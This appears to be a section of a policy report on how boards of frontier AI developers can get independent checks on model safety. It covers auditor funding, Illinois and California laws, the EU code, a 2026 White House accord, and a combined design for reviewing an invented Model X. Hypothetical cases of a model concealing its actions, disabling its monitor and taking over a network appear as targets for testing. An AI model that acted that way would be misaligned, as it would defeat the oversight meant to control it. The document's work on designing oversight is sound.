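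A board staff could do much of the work of an AAL-2 audit, such as repeating a sample of the company's tests and checking its safety case. Brundage and colleagues would not count that as an audit, because they consider a company's internal audit function, on its own, too close to the company to give credible assurance. That is a good reason for the public not to rely on a board staff, since customers and insurers may doubt the directors as well as the managers. But a director mainly needs someone independent of management, and a staff hired by the board can meet that need. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that boards receive the full, unredacted audit report. Part-time directors would get more out of it if they had analysts to compare it with management's account.

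### Who should pay the auditors

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them. Banning fees that depend on the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still want next year's contract.

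Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose the assessors, pay them and periodically rotate them between companies. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their 2025 estimate. Even $10 million would pay for 16 AAL-1 audits at the upper estimate of $600,000 each, so enough qualified auditors would probably be harder to find than the money.

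The fund would prevent a developer from choosing a lenient assessor, but it couldn't force the developer to give assessors access to its systems. It would also need protection from its contributors, because if contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked a critical report could threaten to stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, help set up the fund.

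Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator. Insurers have a strong incentive to get accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an AI catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay, and insurers may refuse to cover it. Koivula and Tlaie think the law would have to clarify who is liable for such harm before insurance could work well. A compulsory levy, with a regulator assigning the auditors, seems to offer the most independence because the developer could neither pick the auditor nor withhold the fee. However, it would need new legislation, and there is little evidence yet about how well any of these funding methods works.

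A board committee can reduce the conflict of interest by hiring the outside evaluator itself. American law already makes the audit committee of a listed company responsible for appointing its financial auditor. The company still pays for the work, but its managers no longer choose who checks them.

### What the law asks for

A board staff would not satisfy any of the new requirements for outside checks, but it could be the internal team that the White House accord calls for.

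Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring outside audits of AI developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Akerman says the audits are meant to find out whether developers follow their own stated protocols.

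A board's staff is part of the company, so it can't serve as the third-party auditor. The staff would still be useful to a board in Illinois because a yearly compliance audit, like an internal audit, could miss a weak evaluation harness and would come too late for most releases.

California's approach is voluntary. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Such an organisation may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also consider whether the organisation is independent of that company in its operations and management, as a board staff would not be.

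SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard recognised under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That gives developers some reason to commission one. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A board could use the registry to find an auditor.

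The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. A board staff isn't external, so it wouldn't meet this requirement. Brundage and colleagues note that signing is voluntary, that developers who sign and comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act, and that Meta had not signed by January 2026.

The White House accord comes closest to describing a board staff. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company commits to controls on its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator.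 An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

If the internal team reports to management, it is another group of employees checking their own executives' work. If it reports to the board committee, it is close to being a board staff, and it should verify repairs but leave the repair work to management, or it will end up checking its own work.

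The signatories have four weeks to set this up, which is long enough to give existing employees new titles but too short to recruit 25 analysts. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have the board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

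Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest because her company sells such assessments, but directors should ask the same question. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit oversight body that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

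### Whether evaluations just make developers look responsible

Some critics who fear that AI could cause human extinction think evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation can prevent a disaster only if a bad result forces the developer to stop, which no law requires, and that inviting outsiders in makes the developer look more responsible. They also think evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because in practice an outsider with a few days' access has to show that the model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe.

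This objection applies to a board staff too. A company could advertise its independent analysts without ever publishing anything they found.

Defenders of evaluations reply that lawmakers can more easily require them once people know how to do them. Illinois's audit requirement somewhat supports this argument. Evaluations have also led to improvements without any law. For example, they led Anthropic to correct its sabotage report and fix its monitoring. Neither example shows that an evaluator can stop a dangerous release, which is what the critics care about most.

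A board staff can answer that point better, because it would report to people who can stop a release, as OpenAI's SSC can. Directors could also put the burden of proof back on management by deciding, before a review starts, that any claim the release depends on will count as unproven until the staff or an outside evaluator confirms it. In the Model X example, the claim that monitoring would catch misbehaviour would then count against the release, because the head of security didn't let the staff test it. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

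The directors would have to decide how much evidence is enough, since nobody can prove that a model never misbehaves. Without such a rule, the critics could easily be right that the staff would write careful memos about releases that were going to happen anyway. The company shouldn't mention the staff in a system card unless it publishes their conclusions there.

### A design that combines them

A board could have its own small staff and still use outsiders for most of the testing. The six-person unit described earlier could choose the questions, commission the tests, read the unredacted reports and track whether management fixes the problems.

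The staff would start by signing contracts with two outside evaluators in each major field, well before a release. AEF-1 describes 20 business days as often necessary for a review. That is as long as the average gap between Anthropic's recent releases, so a single evaluator would have no time between reviews to write new tests.

The board committee would hire the outside evaluator. Their contract would entitle the board's staff to the full report at the same time as management, and management could correct facts but not conclusions. The evaluator could publish the scope of its work, how long it had and which requests the company refused.

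About six weeks before the release, the staff would decide who should check each claim. For the invented Model X, it might divide the work like this:

| Claim | Who tests it | What the board staff does |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot take over an undefended network | Outside hacking specialists, with a larger computing budget than management used | Confirms the checkpoint and reads the transcripts of successful attacks |
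| It does not conceal its actions | An alignment evaluator, using situations the company has not seen | Re-scores a random sample of management's transcripts |
| Monitoring would catch it exceeding its instructions | Outside testers, who attack a copy of the monitoring software | Obtains the copy or takes a refusal to the committee's chair |
| It gives novices no significant laboratory help | A biology evaluator, who reviews the existing evidence | Reports what is missing and asks directors to fund a trial |
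| It refuses requests for harmful code | Nobody outside | Re-scores 200 results |
| It gives no significant help with nuclear weapons | A government agency | Checks which version the agency tested |

Suppose the hacking specialists take over the network in two of ten attempts. Management promises a filter to block such attacks. The staff records the problem, the manager responsible, the deadline and the test that would show the filter works. The specialists then try again with the filter in place, and the directors see the result before they vote. METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring lacked this last step.

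The board staff should itself re-run at least one difficult evaluation in every review. Otherwise, its engineers would gradually shift to managing contracts and lose the ability to spot a weak report.

This design would probably cost less than a 25-person staff. The six-person unit costs about $6 million a year. Four outside reviews at $600,000 each, eight smaller tests at an assumed $150,000 each and one AAL-2 audit at $1 million would add $4.6 million. If the outsiders used as much computing for re-runs as the 25-person staff, that would add $3.6 million, bringing the total to $14.2 million, compared with $23.5 million for the larger staff. The real saving is smaller, because the $23.5 million includes about $3 million for laboratory trials and human comparison groups, which the $14.2 million leaves out.

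### Where the combined design could fail

There may not be enough experts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. If five developers each hired a 25-person board staff, they would need 125 people with similar skills. Six-person staffs would require only 30 people in total, but the boards would then compete with management, governments and each other for the same outside evaluators.

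An outside evaluator could end up reviewing its own work. Apollo and METR already assess OpenAI under agreements with the company, and the SSC might ask Apollo to check a claim that relied on Apollo's own earlier work. The staff should then choose a different evaluator, but in a narrow field there may not be one. Even two separate organisations can miss the same problems if their researchers learned the same methods from the same people.

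Strict rules on conflicts of interest could make the shortage worse, because so many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest banning lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator that works only with frontier developers could hardly stay below that limit, because there are so few developers.

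Dividing the work can also leave gaps. One evaluator might find that Model X can't break into a network while the monitor is running, and another might find that the monitor catches most misbehaviour. Neither would have tested whether the model can switch off the monitor and then break in. The head of the board staff should therefore take responsibility for the whole review and give directors a signed list of the important combinations that nobody tested.

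The design is weakest when the directors don't want bad news. They could ask for easy tests, decline to renew a critical evaluator's contract, or keep an alarming report confidential and approve the release. The company would still look well supervised, because it would have its own analysts, respected outside evaluators and an active safety committee. An evaluator that can publish its scope and the requests the company refused could alert the public to some of this. It could reveal that the directors had ignored a clear warning only if its contract also allowed it to disclose that it had warned them.
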